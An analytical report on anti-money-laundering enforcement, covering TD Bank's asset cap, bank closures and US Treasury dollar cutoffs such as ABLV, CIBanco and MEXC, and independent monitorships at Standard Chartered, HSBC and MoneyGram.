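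| Year under the cap | Missing assets | Profit lost that year | Total lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22 billion | $136 million | $136 million |
| 2 | $44 billion | $279 million | $415 million |
| 3 | $68 billion | $429 million | $844 million |
| 6 | $148 billion | $925 million | $3.1 billion |

On these assumptions, the cap's total cost is about a quarter of the penalties after three years and exceeds them in the sixth year. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 3% a year, the three-year loss falls to about $500 million. A 7% cut would reduce annual profit by roughly another $190 million.

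The calculation probably overstates the cost for a well-run bank, which can sell its least profitable assets and use the room for better ones, but it leaves out customers who go to a competitor and never return. Even so, it shows why a cap puts different pressure on managers than a fine does. They cannot set aside money for a cap once and move on, and the surest way to reduce the cost is to satisfy the regulator sooner.

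### TD Bank since the plea

TD Bank made room under the cap by selling assets. It moved to sell $9 billion in home loans, according to *Former TD Bank worker pleads guilty to $4.8M money laundering* (Once, 2026). That was about 2% of the assets it was allowed to hold. Group chief executive Bharat Masrani announced in September 2024 that he would retire the following April and took "full responsibility" for the scandal, The Logic reported. Raymond Chun now runs the group.

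The bank has spent far more on compliance than it did under the flat budget. It nearly doubled its AML staff in the six months to May 2024, while it was under investigation. In 2026 it spent $561 million repairing its American controls, and it expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank as it reports* (2026). Chun expects management to finish its planned repairs in 2027. Finishing them would not by itself lift the cap, because the bank must then show that the new controls work and keep working.

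Leo Salom, who heads the American business, said in December 2026 that the programme was much stronger than a year earlier. The higher spending makes this plausible, but it is the bank's own assessment. On the same call, Chun said that the group had beaten its target for cost savings by almost 90%, partly by using fewer outside contractors. There is no evidence that the savings came from AML work, but the bank's compliance officers once counted flat costs as an achievement, so its monitors have good reason to check whether any did.

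The cap has not stopped the American business from making more money. Place (2026), in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, reported rapidly growing quarterly profits there in August 2026. Selling weaker assets may have helped, and the bank might have earned more without the cap. Since profits can still rise under the cap, shareholders may feel less urgency than the table suggests.

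TD Bank also plans to open 100 American branches by the end of 2028, enlarging its network by about 9%, though the OCC would have to approve them. New branches attract deposits, so if the cap were still in force, the bank would have to keep shrinking elsewhere to use those deposits. The plan suggests that management expects the OCC to ease the cap by then.

### Prison for branch staff

By December 2024, prosecutors had charged more than two dozen people over the laundering schemes, but only two of them worked for TD Bank. More cases against employees followed. In July 2026, two former mid-level employees received prison sentences for helping move nearly half a billion dollars through the bank (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*).

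Gerardo Aquino, a former employee in Florida, pleaded guilty that autumn to taking bribes and conspiring to launder about $4.8 million. He had registered 86 accounts at one Miami address and lifted restrictions on accounts the bank had frozen, according to Once. He received just over $8,000 in bribes and faces sentencing in March 2027. Another employee with the same surname, Wilfredo Aquino, admitted helping Sze. He took more than $11,000 in gift cards, although a colleague had warned him that the activity looked like laundering, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering*.

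These employees took bribes, which makes their guilt relatively easy to prove. The executives who kept the budget flat did far more to open the bank to launderers, but TD Bank reported mostly financial punishments for its staff. By December 2024 it had withheld about $2.1 million in pay and expected to withhold up to $5.5 million more. The two sums together are about a quarter of 1% of what the bank paid in penalties. It had also replaced its AML chief and the head of its American programme in 2023. The plea agreement protects no individual, so prosecutors can still charge executives.

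### Growth limits at other banks

The best-known asset cap was imposed on Wells Fargo in a case unrelated to money laundering. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap covered the whole group, so Wells Fargo, unlike Toronto-Dominion, could not expand in another country while it made repairs. The Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025, more than seven years later, which shows that even a limit that grows more costly every year does not guarantee a quick repair.

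European regulators have limited new customers more often than assets. In 2021 the German regulator, BaFin, limited the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month because of weak AML controls. It removed the limit in 2024. Such a limit hurts a young bank that depends on adding customers sooner than a cap on assets would. It also slows how quickly the bank takes on customers it cannot yet check properly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has gone further in some cases and temporarily stopped firms from taking deposits from new customers, as Willkie notes.

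The British regulator chose a narrower limit for two other online banks, Starling and Monzo. They were supposed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers until their controls improved, but neither complied. Starling opened more than 54,000 such accounts between 2021 and 2023, and the regulator fined it £29 million in 2024. Monzo accepted more than 34,000 high-risk customers between 2020 and 2022, and the regulator fined it £21 million in 2025. Both fines also covered wider weaknesses in the banks' controls.

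A ban on high-risk customers seems better aimed than TD Bank's asset cap because it leaves ordinary customers alone, but it is harder to enforce against a bank with poor controls. A bank can obey the ban only if it can tell which customers are high-risk, and regulators had imposed it on Starling and Monzo because they were bad at this. TD Bank, which once had 1.6 million customers without a risk rating, would have struggled with the same rule. Limits on total assets or new customers are easier to enforce because a regulator can check total assets from a bank's accounts and count new customers without judging their risk.

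## Institutions that were closed or cut off from the dollar

The OCC limited TD Bank's growth but let it stay open. Other institutions did not survive their money-laundering scandals. Some lost their operating licences, supervisors seized others without warning, and others collapsed after the US Treasury moved to cut them off from the dollar.

### Closed by their supervisors

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries. Its headquarters were in London, but its parent company was registered in Luxembourg and much of its business was in the Cayman Islands, so no single supervisor oversaw the whole bank. In January 1990 BCCI pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money. It forfeited about $15 million and stayed open.

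BCCI collapsed the following year because of fraud. In June 1991 its auditor, Price Waterhouse, told the Bank of England that BCCI had falsified its accounts for years to hide enormous losses. On 5 July supervisors in several countries seized BCCI's offices at the same time. Hundreds of thousands of depositors lost access to their money, and the liquidators needed more than a decade to recover most of it. The US Congress responded in 1992 by creating the charter-termination procedure that TD Bank later avoided.

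Singapore closed a bank with far less disruption in 2016. BSI, a Swiss private bank, had handled money for people connected with 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund from which officials and their associates stole billions of dollars. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had found weaknesses at BSI's Singapore subsidiary in 2011 and 2014. On 24 May 2016 it announced that it would withdraw the subsidiary's licence, its first closure of a merchant bank since 1984. It also fined the subsidiary 13.3 million Singapore dollars for 41 breaches and referred six current and former staff to prosecutors.

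BSI's customers kept their deposits. Another Swiss bank, EFG, was already buying the whole group, and their accounts could move to EFG or to BSI in Switzerland. The Swiss regulator approved the purchase on condition that EFG dissolve BSI within a year. Unlike BCCI, BSI was solvent and had a buyer, so the authorities could close it without a run on its deposits.

### ABLV, from notice to liquidation in 13 days

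Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can name a foreign bank as a "primary money laundering concern" if it finds reasonable grounds. It can then choose among five special measures. The first four make American banks keep extra records or report information. The fifth bars them from holding correspondent accounts for the named bank or sets conditions on those accounts. The Treasury's FinCEN must propose a rule and invite comments before imposing the fifth.

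In theory, the bank can defend itself before it loses anything. ABLV, then Latvia's third-largest bank, was finished before the comment period was a quarter over. These are the main events of February 2018:

- **13 February:** FinCEN announced that it planned to bar ABLV from correspondent accounts. It alleged that the bank had made money laundering a pillar of its business and had handled payments linked to North Korea's weapons programme. ABLV denied the allegations.
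- **16 February:** FinCEN published the proposal, with comments due on 17 April.
- **19 February:** The Latvian regulator halted ABLV's payments on instructions from the European Central Bank (ECB). Customers had withdrawn about €600 million, and the bank could no longer make dollar payments.
- **23 February:** The ECB declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. The EU's authority for failing banks decided that rescuing it was not in the public interest.
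- **26 February:** ABLV's shareholders voted to liquidate it.

The ECB withdrew the licence in July. FinCEN's proposal had no legal force when the bank collapsed, but American banks had little reason to keep an account they would probably soon have to close, and depositors could foresee those closures.

ABLV had operated under Latvian and European supervision for years. Danièle Nouy, who then headed banking supervision at the ECB, said it was embarrassing that Europe had depended on the American authorities to act. The ECB could judge whether a bank had enough capital and cash, but national authorities were responsible for money-laundering controls.

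### CIBanco, Intercam and Vector

Congress gave the Treasury a faster power in 2024 through the FEND Off Fentanyl Act. If FinCEN finds that a foreign institution is a primary laundering concern in connection with opioid trafficking, it can ban its correspondent accounts and transfers of funds to or from it by order, without first proposing a rule. *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting Certain Transmittals of Funds Involving CIBanco S.A* explains that FinCEN need not consider any particular factor before making such a finding, although the agency chose to follow those in section 311.

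On 25 June 2025 FinCEN used its power under the FEND Off Fentanyl Act for the first time, against two Mexican banks and a brokerage. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that FinCEN judged milder measures insufficient and chose the most restrictive one available. The evidence in the table comes from *Takes First Actions Under FEND Off Fentanyl Act* (U.S. Treasury).

| Firm | Size | Published examples | What became of it |
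|---|---|---|---|
| CIBanco | Over $7 billion in assets | In 2023 an employee knowingly helped open an account intended to launder $10 million for a Gulf Cartel member. The bank processed over $2.1 million in payments to Chinese companies that shipped fentanyl ingredients. | Mexico oversaw the sale of its main assets and began liquidating it |
| Intercam | Over $4 billion in assets | In late 2022 executives met suspected members of the Jalisco cartel to discuss laundering. A Chinese company linked to a chemical shipper received over $1.5 million through the bank. | Kapital, a Mexican financial group, bought its main businesses |
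| Vector | Nearly $11 billion under management | A Sinaloa Cartel courier laundered $2 million through the firm between 2013 and 2021. It also completed over $1 million in payments to Chinese companies that had shipped fentanyl ingredients. | Its clients moved to Finamex, another brokerage |

All three firms denied the allegations. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the US government had not shown Mexico any proof. Mexico's finance ministry said the only information it could check concerned transfers to legally registered Chinese companies, and that hundreds of other Mexican companies made similar payments.

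The ministry's objection weakens the evidence about chemical payments, because a bank may not know what a legal company ships. It does not address the allegations about the CIBanco employee or the Intercam executives. Those are much more serious but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the Treasury's announcement named none of the people involved and FinCEN said it had relied partly on non-public information.

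The orders were due to take effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Thompson Hine, but they began to damage the firms immediately. Mexico's banking regulator took over management of all three within days. Foley & Lardner's *FinCEN Exercises New Authority Targeting Mexico-Based Financial Institutions* reports that Visa suspended international transactions on CIBanco's cards. Mexico also began moving the two banks' trust businesses, which hold property on behalf of others, to state-owned banks.

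FinCEN postponed the ban twice, first to 4 September and then to 20 October, which gave the firms and the Mexican authorities almost four months to find buyers. ABLV, by contrast, collapsed in less than two weeks. CIBanco sued FinCEN in August but soon withdrew the case. In October, shortly before the ban began, the Mexican regulator revoked CIBanco's licence at the request of the bank's shareholders.

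The ban then hindered the bank's liquidation because it also covered payments the liquidator needed to make. In April, FinCEN (2026) amended the order to permit any transfer that Mexico's liquidator considers necessary. FinCEN also noted that Mexico had taken steps to prevent the sales of CIBanco's assets from creating new laundering risks.

### Operation Economic Outcast

In 2026 the Treasury used these powers against institutions it accused of helping Iran. It announced the campaign on 24 August, during a war with Iran, and said in *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* that it aimed to cut every economic lifeline of the Iranian government.

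Four days later FinCEN proposed a section 311 ban on the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank. According to Willkie's *FinCEN and OFAC target Banque Misr UAE* (2026), the Treasury estimated that the branches had handled about $1.8 billion for more than a hundred companies with suspected links to Iran's hidden banking networks. Orrick's *Treasury takes coordinated actions targeting Iranian access to UAE banking channels* (2026) describes the proposal as covering only those branches, so the rest of the bank could keep its dollar accounts.

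In *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*, the U.S. Treasury accused the Russian bank VTB of helping Iran evade sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 10 September that the United States would sanction a large bank the following Monday.

VTB is large, but it had little left to lose in the United States because OFAC had already blocked it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. VTB held nearly 20% of Russia's banking assets at the time, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Blocking Sanctions on VTB Bank and Other Major Russian Financial Institutions*. The new designation may have warned other banks against dealing with VTB, but it did not show that Washington would cut off a large bank that still relied on dollars.

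In September OFAC also sanctioned Golden Global, a Turkish investment bank, and two of its subsidiaries. It accused them of facilitating trade between China and the Qods Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Golden Global was the first bank in a NATO country to be sanctioned in the campaign. An OFAC designation goes further than a section 311 measure because it also freezes any property the bank has in the United States.

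After 100 days the Treasury said the campaign had severely disrupted Iran's oil trade and weakened its currency, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran crypto evasion networks test US sanctions after 100-day Treasury drive*. The rial had lost more than 60% of its value in less than a year. But the United States was also blockading Iran and had carried out military strikes, so the currency's fall is weak evidence of what the action against banks achieved.

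### MEXC, an exchange with no licence to lose

On 6 November 2026 FinCEN ordered American financial institutions to stop all transfers to and from MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange. It used section 9714 of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act, which, like the fentanyl law, allows a ban by order. FinCEN had used the same power against PM2BTC, a smaller exchange business, in *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting the Transmittal of Funds Involving PM2BTC* (2024).

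The Treasury said MEXC had facilitated at least $16 billion in transactions connected to sanctions evasion and cybercrime between May 2021 and May 2026. *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026) gives some of the details:

- MEXC exchanged about $1 billion directly with more than 40 Iranian exchange businesses.
- It handled nearly $1.5 billion linked to Russian sanctions evasion, of which $232 million involved sanctioned parties directly.
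- It was still dealing in June 2026 with Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange, and with Grinex, its successor.

By September MEXC was processing more than $1 billion a day, so the $16 billion equals at most about 16 days of trading at that rate. Even a small share of a large exchange's business can be worth a lot to a sanctioned government.

Withdrawing a licence would not have worked against MEXC, because it had none in Seychelles or Dubai. MEXC Global Ltd was registered in Seychelles but never had permission to offer cryptocurrency services there, and it ceased to exist in December 2024, according to the Seychelles FSA's *Public Statement*. Dubai's regulator, VARA, fined MEXC in June 2026 for serving customers without a licence from 2022 to April 2026 and for failing to do required identity checks (VARA, 2026).

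The order was due to take effect on 10 December, 30 days after publication. It may hurt MEXC less than FinCEN's notice hurt ABLV, because a bank needs correspondent accounts to move dollars, whereas an exchange's customers can send it cryptocurrency from anywhere. American exchanges will have to refuse transfers to MEXC, but many foreign ones will not have to.

Exchanges can also return under new names, as Garantex did, which is harder for a bank with branches and depositors. FinCEN (2025) banned American banks from holding accounts for Huione Group, a Cambodian network that had laundered money for North Korean hackers and for investment scams. Eight months later FinCEN (2026) proposed extending the ban to the company H-Pay Service and to any "successor entity".

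### The due-process complaint

A foreign bank named by FinCEN has fewer protections than a person accused of laundering in an American court, who can see the prosecution's evidence and answer it before a jury. The bank may learn of the accusation only when it becomes public, and may never see the classified evidence behind it. FinCEN needs only reasonable grounds for its finding, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Section 311 lets the bank comment before a ban becomes final, but ABLV's collapse shows that this can be of little use. The fentanyl and Russian laundering laws do not require FinCEN to take comments.

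The government answers that these measures protect the American financial system and do not punish anyone. They bind American banks, and a foreign bank has no general right to an account in New York. Advance warning would also give criminals time to move their money, and publishing intelligence could expose its sources. These are good reasons to act before a trial, but they are weaker reasons to withhold evidence that is not secret, a point an American judge made in the FBME case.

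FBME was registered in Tanzania but did most of its business in Cyprus. In July 2014 FinCEN named it under section 311, alleging that it served organised criminals and a financier of the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Within days, Cyprus's central bank took control of FBME's operations in the country. FinCEN made the ban final a year later, and FBME sued in Washington.

In August 2015 Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the ban the day before it was due to take effect. He found that FinCEN had probably broken the law by failing to disclose unclassified evidence it had relied on and to consider milder measures properly. FinCEN released more material and issued the ban again in March 2016. That September Cooper found that FinCEN still had not answered FBME's criticism of how it had used suspicious activity reports, and sent the rule back to FinCEN. In April 2017, after FinCEN gave a fuller explanation,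 he upheld the ban.

Although FBME won twice in court, Cyprus revoked its branch licence in December 2015 and Tanzania closed the rest of the bank in May 2017. The judge made FinCEN explain its decision better, but he did not hold a trial on whether FBME had laundered money. Section 311 also allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone, so a bank may have to argue against material it cannot read.

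The owners of Banca Privada d'Andorra never got a ruling on the evidence against the bank. FinCEN named it a primary money laundering concern in March 2015, and Andorra took it over almost immediately. FinCEN withdrew its finding the next year because the bank no longer posed a threat. An appeals court then refused to hear the owners' case, since a ruling against FinCEN could not give them back a bank that Andorra controlled.

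FinCEN could reduce this problem without giving criminals advance warning. It could disclose its unclassified evidence when it announces a ban, and allow a few months before the ban takes effect, as it eventually did in Mexico. These steps wouldn't protect a bank from a run, but they would give a wrongly accused firm more time and information to defend itself.

### Why the largest banks stay open

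Part of the explanation is legal. Section 311 and the two newer powers apply to institutions operating outside the United States, so FinCEN cannot use them against TD Bank. It also has little need to, because American authorities can fine a US bank, send in a monitor or limit its growth. They cannot order a Mexican bank to rebuild its controls, so cutting it off from the dollar may be the strongest tool they have.

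Large foreign groups have also stayed open, so nationality does not fully explain which institutions were cut off. The Treasury could have considered section 311 against HSBC's Mexican bank in 2012, but the group kept its access to dollars even though investigators had traced $881 million in drug money. The examples FinCEN published against CIBanco, Intercam and Vector total about $17 million. FinCEN may have had evidence of much more, but the published total is only about 2% of the HSBC figure.

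HSBC had begun the costly work of fixing its anti-money-laundering controls by 2012, which gave the authorities a reason not to cut it off from the dollar. Large banks also do mostly lawful business, while ABLV depended heavily on the foreign customers who worried FinCEN. This difference is a weaker explanation for the treatment of CIBanco, which had more than 200 branches and offered ordinary current accounts and car loans.

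A bank's size matters under section 311 because the Treasury must first consider whether a measure would seriously harm the international payment system or legitimate business. Closing HSBC's accounts could have disturbed that system, while closing a small Latvian bank's would hardly affect it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Bessent asked, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" when he launched the campaign against Iran's trading partners.

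American banks have occasionally disappeared after laundering scandals, usually through a sale, as Riggs Bank did in 2005. Supervisors did close BCCI, a large bank, but by then it was probably insolvent and no government was prepared to support it.

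## What independent monitors found at Standard Chartered, HSBC and MoneyGram

When authorities let a bank stay open after a money-laundering scandal, they often require a monitor to test its controls for several years to see whether the bank is repairing them. Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, is the most revealing case because its monitor found a serious failure and a regulator punished the bank for it. Monitoring at HSBC and the money-transfer company MoneyGram had less clear results.

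### How a monitorship works

The company hires and pays the monitor, but the authority that required the monitor must approve the choice. HSBC had to propose three candidates, and the Justice Department could reject them all and suggest its own. The candidates needed experience of anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, knowledge of American and British law, and enough independence from the bank to judge it fairly. HSBC also promised not to employ its monitor for a year after the work ended. Bloom's *Building trust from day one* describes the monitor as neither an employee nor an agent of the company or the government.

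The monitor begins with a work plan, which can list the countries to visit and the deadlines for reports, according to the consultancy Stout. The company then opens its files and systems and lets the monitor interview staff. After a first review, the monitor usually returns each year to check whether the company has carried out earlier recommendations. A company that objects to a recommendation can normally propose another way to reach the same goal. HSBC's monitor could also relax impractical measures in the bank's agreement if the U.S. Department of Justice approved.

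The reports go to the company and the authorities, and the public rarely sees them. Binance's monitors, for example, report in confidence.

A dissatisfied monitor can refuse to certify that a company's controls work, but cannot fine or prosecute the company. The authorities decide whether to extend the monitorship, impose another penalty or revive the criminal charges.

### Standard Chartered's first settlements

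In August 2012 Standard Chartered agreed to pay $340 million to New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) and to accept a monitor for at least two years. The monitor would report directly to the regulator, according to *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services* (Lawsky, 2012). From 2001 to 2007 the bank had removed or left out Iranian names from dollar payments worth about $250 billion. Some of the payments might have been legal, like some of those HSBC concealed.

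In December the bank forfeited another $227 million under a two-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) with the Justice Department. The Federal Reserve (2012) added a $100 million penalty, bringing the total to $667 million. The DPA did not at first require a monitor of its own.

Standard Chartered told NYDFS in November 2011 that it had significantly improved every part of its sanctions controls since 2007, but events over the next two years gave regulators reason to want such claims checked independently.

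### The test that exposed the software

NYDFS's monitor was Ellen Zimiles of the consultancy Navigant, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Standard Charter to Pay $300 Million to Settle Charges*. She examined the software that Standard Chartered's New York branch used to look for suspicious patterns in completed dollar payments. The bank explained in its *New York State Department of Financial Services’ Consent Order* (2014) that this software is separate from the filter that stops payments involving sanctioned parties.

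The branch had a rulebook describing each pattern the software was supposed to detect. The monitor tried to reproduce the software's searches on old transaction data by following the rulebook. Most of the searches did not match their descriptions, and some contained errors or were incomplete. A reviewer who only read the rulebook would probably have missed this. As a result of these faults, the software had missed a significant number of potentially high-risk payments, many of them from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The bank had not noticed because it had tested the software too little before and after installing it.

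In August 2014 NYDFS (2014) fined Standard Chartered $300 million, almost as much as its original penalty. It also restricted the bank's business:

- The New York branch had to stop processing dollar payments for high-risk retail business clients of the Hong Kong subsidiary.
- The bank had to drop most of its small and medium-sized business clients in the UAE. If it took more than 90 days, the branch would have to stop processing their dollar payments, unless NYDFS allowed more time.
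- The branch could not open a dollar current account for a new customer without NYDFS's approval.
- The bank could not move the affected clients to another branch or subsidiary to avoid the limits.

The main limits were to stay in place until the monitor approved the software's searches. This gave the monitor unusual power and gave the bank a reason to finish quickly, much as TD Bank's asset cap did a decade later. The limits were narrower than that cap because they mostly affected the business where the monitor had found problems.

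NYDFS had the monitor and the bank agree on how to identify high-risk clients, whereas the later British bans left Starling and Monzo to identify theirs alone. The monitor also reviewed the risks of the Hong Kong business every month.

### The Iranian payments

While the monitor was testing the New York software, customers in Iran could still send payment orders to the bank's Dubai branch. NYDFS's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019) counts nearly 15,000 illegal payments worth more than $600 million for Iranian parties between November 2008 and July 2014. Most came before the monitor started work, but several dozen passed through New York as late as 2014.

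Some customers faxed their instructions. In late 2009 an AML officer in Dubai realised that the faxes could show Iran's telephone code, +98, and drafted a rule requiring staff to check a sample of faxes for it. Business staff complained about the extra work, so a senior sanctions officer in Britain removed the check. The bank finally blocked faxes from Iran in May 2014, which took less than a week.

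In March 2012 compliance staff discovered that dozens of other customers had logged in to online banking from Iran. A technician said Iranian addresses could be blocked "if the business agrees", but the bank did not fully cut off access from sanctioned countries until July 2014.

Standard Chartered also ignored a warning from another bank. In April 2010 that bank rejected a payment from a customer of the Dubai branch because it knew the customer was an Iranian company. A manager in Dubai searched for the company online, found the same connection to Iran and saw in the company's file that it had an office in Tehran. The senior sanctions officer in Britain let the payment go ahead after hearing that the owner denied any connection with Iran. The company moved more than $150 million through Standard Chartered between November 2008 and June 2012.

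According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice on Consent of Amended Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), prosecutors learned of the possible later offences through an unrelated investigation. NYDFS had asked the monitor to examine the New York branch's AML operations, not every way a customer could send instructions to Dubai. A payment ordered from Iran could look like an ordinary UAE payment by the time it reached New York, so better monitoring software at the branch might not have caught it.

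### Six extensions and another settlement

Standard Chartered's two-year DPA eventually lasted more than eight years. Prosecutors and the bank extended it six times.

| Date of extension | New end date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 10 December 2017 | More time for repairs and for an investigation of payments after 2007 |
| November 2017 | 28 July 2018 | To end at the same time as the monitor's term |
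| July 2018 | 31 December 2018 | Sanctions controls still below the required standard; investigation unfinished |
| December 2018 | 31 March 2019 | More time for repairs and the investigation |
| March 2019 | 10 April 2019 | More time for repairs and the investigation |
| April 2019 | 9 April 2021 | New settlement over payments from 2007 to 2011 |

The first extension also required a monitor for the prosecutors, and the bank hired Navigant again in July 2015. Navigant already knew the bank, which probably saved time, but a different firm might have noticed problems that Navigant had missed.

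In April 2019 Standard Chartered agreed to pay $947 million to American authorities and £102 million to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, about $1.1 billion in total. The Justice Department took $240 million in forfeiture and announced a $480 million fine, of which it collected only $52 million after crediting payments to other agencies. It added a second conspiracy charge and deferred both charges for another two years.

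The second charge covered conduct from 2007 to 2011, before the bank signed the DPA, so it was not for a new crime committed under the agreement. But the bank had stated in the DPA that it stopped taking new Iranian business in 2007. Freifeld and Viswanatha reported in *U.S. extends scrutiny of Standard Chartered on sanctions compliance* that, when prosecutors first extended the agreement, a spokeswoman for the Manhattan district attorney said they could withdraw it and file charges at any time. Prosecutors instead extended the agreement and required the bank to pay more.

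The U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Admits to Illegally Processing Transactions* announced that a former employee in Dubai had pleaded guilty to helping Iranian customers. The bank dismissed seven employees over the affair, and 14 others involved had already left.

Both monitorships had ended by then, although NYDFS kept an independent consultant at the bank. Prosecutors gave the bank credit for adopting many controls the monitor had recommended. Standard Chartered (2019) said its financial-crime compliance staff had grown sixfold since 2012. The bank's adoption of the recommendations is good evidence that the monitor contributed to the improvements, but the bank was also under investigation for most of that time, which may have prompted some of them.

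### Slow progress at HSBC

HSBC's monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor who ran the compliance firm Exiger. His first annual follow-up report, in January 2015, was about 1,000 pages long, including appendices. The public has seen only a six-page summary that prosecutors filed in court.

*HSBC Not Moving Fast Enough on AML Compliance Corrections* (Pogach, 2015) quotes long passages from the summary. Cherkasky found that HSBC was better at detecting financial crime than in 2012 but that its progress in some areas had been "too slow". He blamed mainly the bank's culture and technology, not bad faith by its leaders. HSBC's computer systems were so poorly connected that investigators could not easily see a customer's banking history when reviewing a suspicious payment.

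HSBC's American investment-banking business showed the cultural problem most clearly. In 2014 auditors and compliance staff criticised its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and senior managers fought the findings. Cherkasky described "combativeness, overblown complaints about factual inaccuracy, and a basic lack of co-operativeness", according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *HSBC monitor cites management resistance amidst progress*. The managers' pressure made the final audit report more favourable to the business. HSBC moved one of the managers to another job and cut his bonus, according to Business Standard's *HSBC is deemed slow to carry out changes*.

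A bank's executives, and the supervisors who rely on its records, often learn about problems through internal audits. The monitor could see that managers had weakened an audit, but someone reading only the finished version would not have known.

HSBC spent more than $680 million to improve its oversight in 2015 and added 2,584 compliance staff. But its monitor, Cherkasky, still could not certify that the bank's controls were reasonably designed to prevent violations, according to Business Recorder's *HSBC comes up short in money laundering vigilance* (2016). Some HSBC companies struggled to get basic information about their customers. HSBC's annual report for 2016 disclosed that Cherkasky had again withheld certification and doubted whether the bank would have an effective programme within the five-year term.

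The DPA nevertheless ended on time in December 2017. Prosecutors could have extended it only if HSBC had knowingly broken its terms, and slow progress is not necessarily a knowing breach. They may also have seen enough improvement in the final year. Without the last reports, outsiders cannot tell whether Cherkasky was eventually satisfied or prosecutors let the agreement end without his approval.

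Leaked documents give another partial view. ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine* found that the bank kept serving alleged criminals, Ponzi schemes and shell companies during the monitorship. The documents included 70 suspicious activity reports (SARs) that HSBC had filed in those years, according to BuzzFeed News. A SAR is not proof of a crime, but filing one means that the bank noticed something. The leak is therefore stronger evidence about HSBC's willingness to keep suspicious customers than about its ability to spot them.

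### Who may read the reports

In November 2015 Hubert Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer in Pennsylvania, asked to see Cherkasky's report, which Judge John Gleeson had ordered prosecutors to give to the court. Prosecutors and HSBC wanted it kept secret. They argued that employees would be less open with the monitor if their words might become public, and that criminals could use the report to find the bank's weaknesses.

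In *Memorandum and Order*, Gleeson (2016) proposed removing details that could identify employees before releasing the monitor's report on HSBC. He found much of the report too general to help a launderer. Hong Kong's banking regulator described it as largely historical, since HSBC had fixed many of the problems or was fixing them. Gleeson argued that if a report revealed extensive laundering for drug traffickers, the court should not sit by while the government did nothing.

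The appeals court overturned Gleeson's order in July 2017. Katzmann (2017), in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.*, reasoned that the public's right to see court records applies only to documents a judge needs for the court's work. Gleeson had not needed the report, because Katzmann also ruled that judges may not supervise a deferred prosecution agreement without signs of impropriety. A whistleblower's letter might provide such signs, but the bank's slow reforms and poor culture did not.

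This standard is hard for an outsider to meet, because the best evidence that prosecutors ignored a damning report would probably be in the report itself. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed with the ruling but urged Congress to change the law, because prosecutors were acting as "prosecutor, jury, and judge". She pointed to a 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, that would have made companies, prosecutors and monitors send courts quarterly progress reports.

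The court left open the possibility of requesting the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and Jason Leopold, a BuzzFeed journalist, did so. In 2022 a judge let the Justice Department withhold the whole report as a bank examination, partly because the Federal Reserve had helped choose the monitor (U.S. Department of Justice, *Leopold v. DOJ*, 2022). The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in March 2024 for the judge to consider whether releasing any part would cause foreseeable harm. The judge again ruled for the department, and the journalists appealed in 2026. Two banking associations and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the department (*Brief of the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association*).

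The concern that criminals could use the report is a much weaker reason to keep all of it secret after eleven years than it was in 2015, when the findings were new.

### MoneyGram's controls get worse

MoneyGram sends money for customers through agents, often shops and other small businesses. Scammers persuaded people to send money by posing as relatives in trouble or by promising lottery winnings, and some agents helped the scammers collect the money. In November 2012 MoneyGram forfeited $100 million and entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement that required a monitor. FinCEN later pursued MoneyGram's former compliance chief separately.

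MoneyGram's fraud controls deteriorated while its deferred prosecution agreement was in force. From April 2015 to October 2016, a faulty computer system failed to block many transfers involving people the company already knew were suspected of fraud. MoneyGram processed at least $125 million in fraudulent transfers during those 18 months. It also failed to fully disclose the weaknesses to the government and did not complete all the improvements it had promised.

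In November 2018 MoneyGram agreed to forfeit another $125 million, the same amount as those transfers, and prosecutors extended its deferred prosecution agreement until May 2021. The settlement also resolved a Federal Trade Commission case accusing the company of violating a 2009 order to prevent fraud. MoneyGram had to follow stricter rules for blocking suspected fraudsters and disciplining agents who drew many complaints.

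A monitor's periodic visits and reports cannot replace a system that has to stop suspect transfers every day, though closer testing might have exposed the failure sooner. The extension gave MoneyGram a financial reason to take the agreement seriously, since prosecutors took back the full value of the fraud they had counted, but they again chose not to seek a conviction.

### Evidence on whether monitors work

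The individual cases cannot show what would have happened without a monitor. Standard Chartered and HSBC also faced fines, investigations and demands from supervisors, any of which could have led them to hire more compliance staff.

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, compared a larger group of companies that had settled with the government. Monitors were associated with 18% to 25% fewer violations while they were on site, but the improvement disappeared after they left. Prosecutors tend to appoint monitors after more serious offences, which makes it harder to isolate the monitor's effect.

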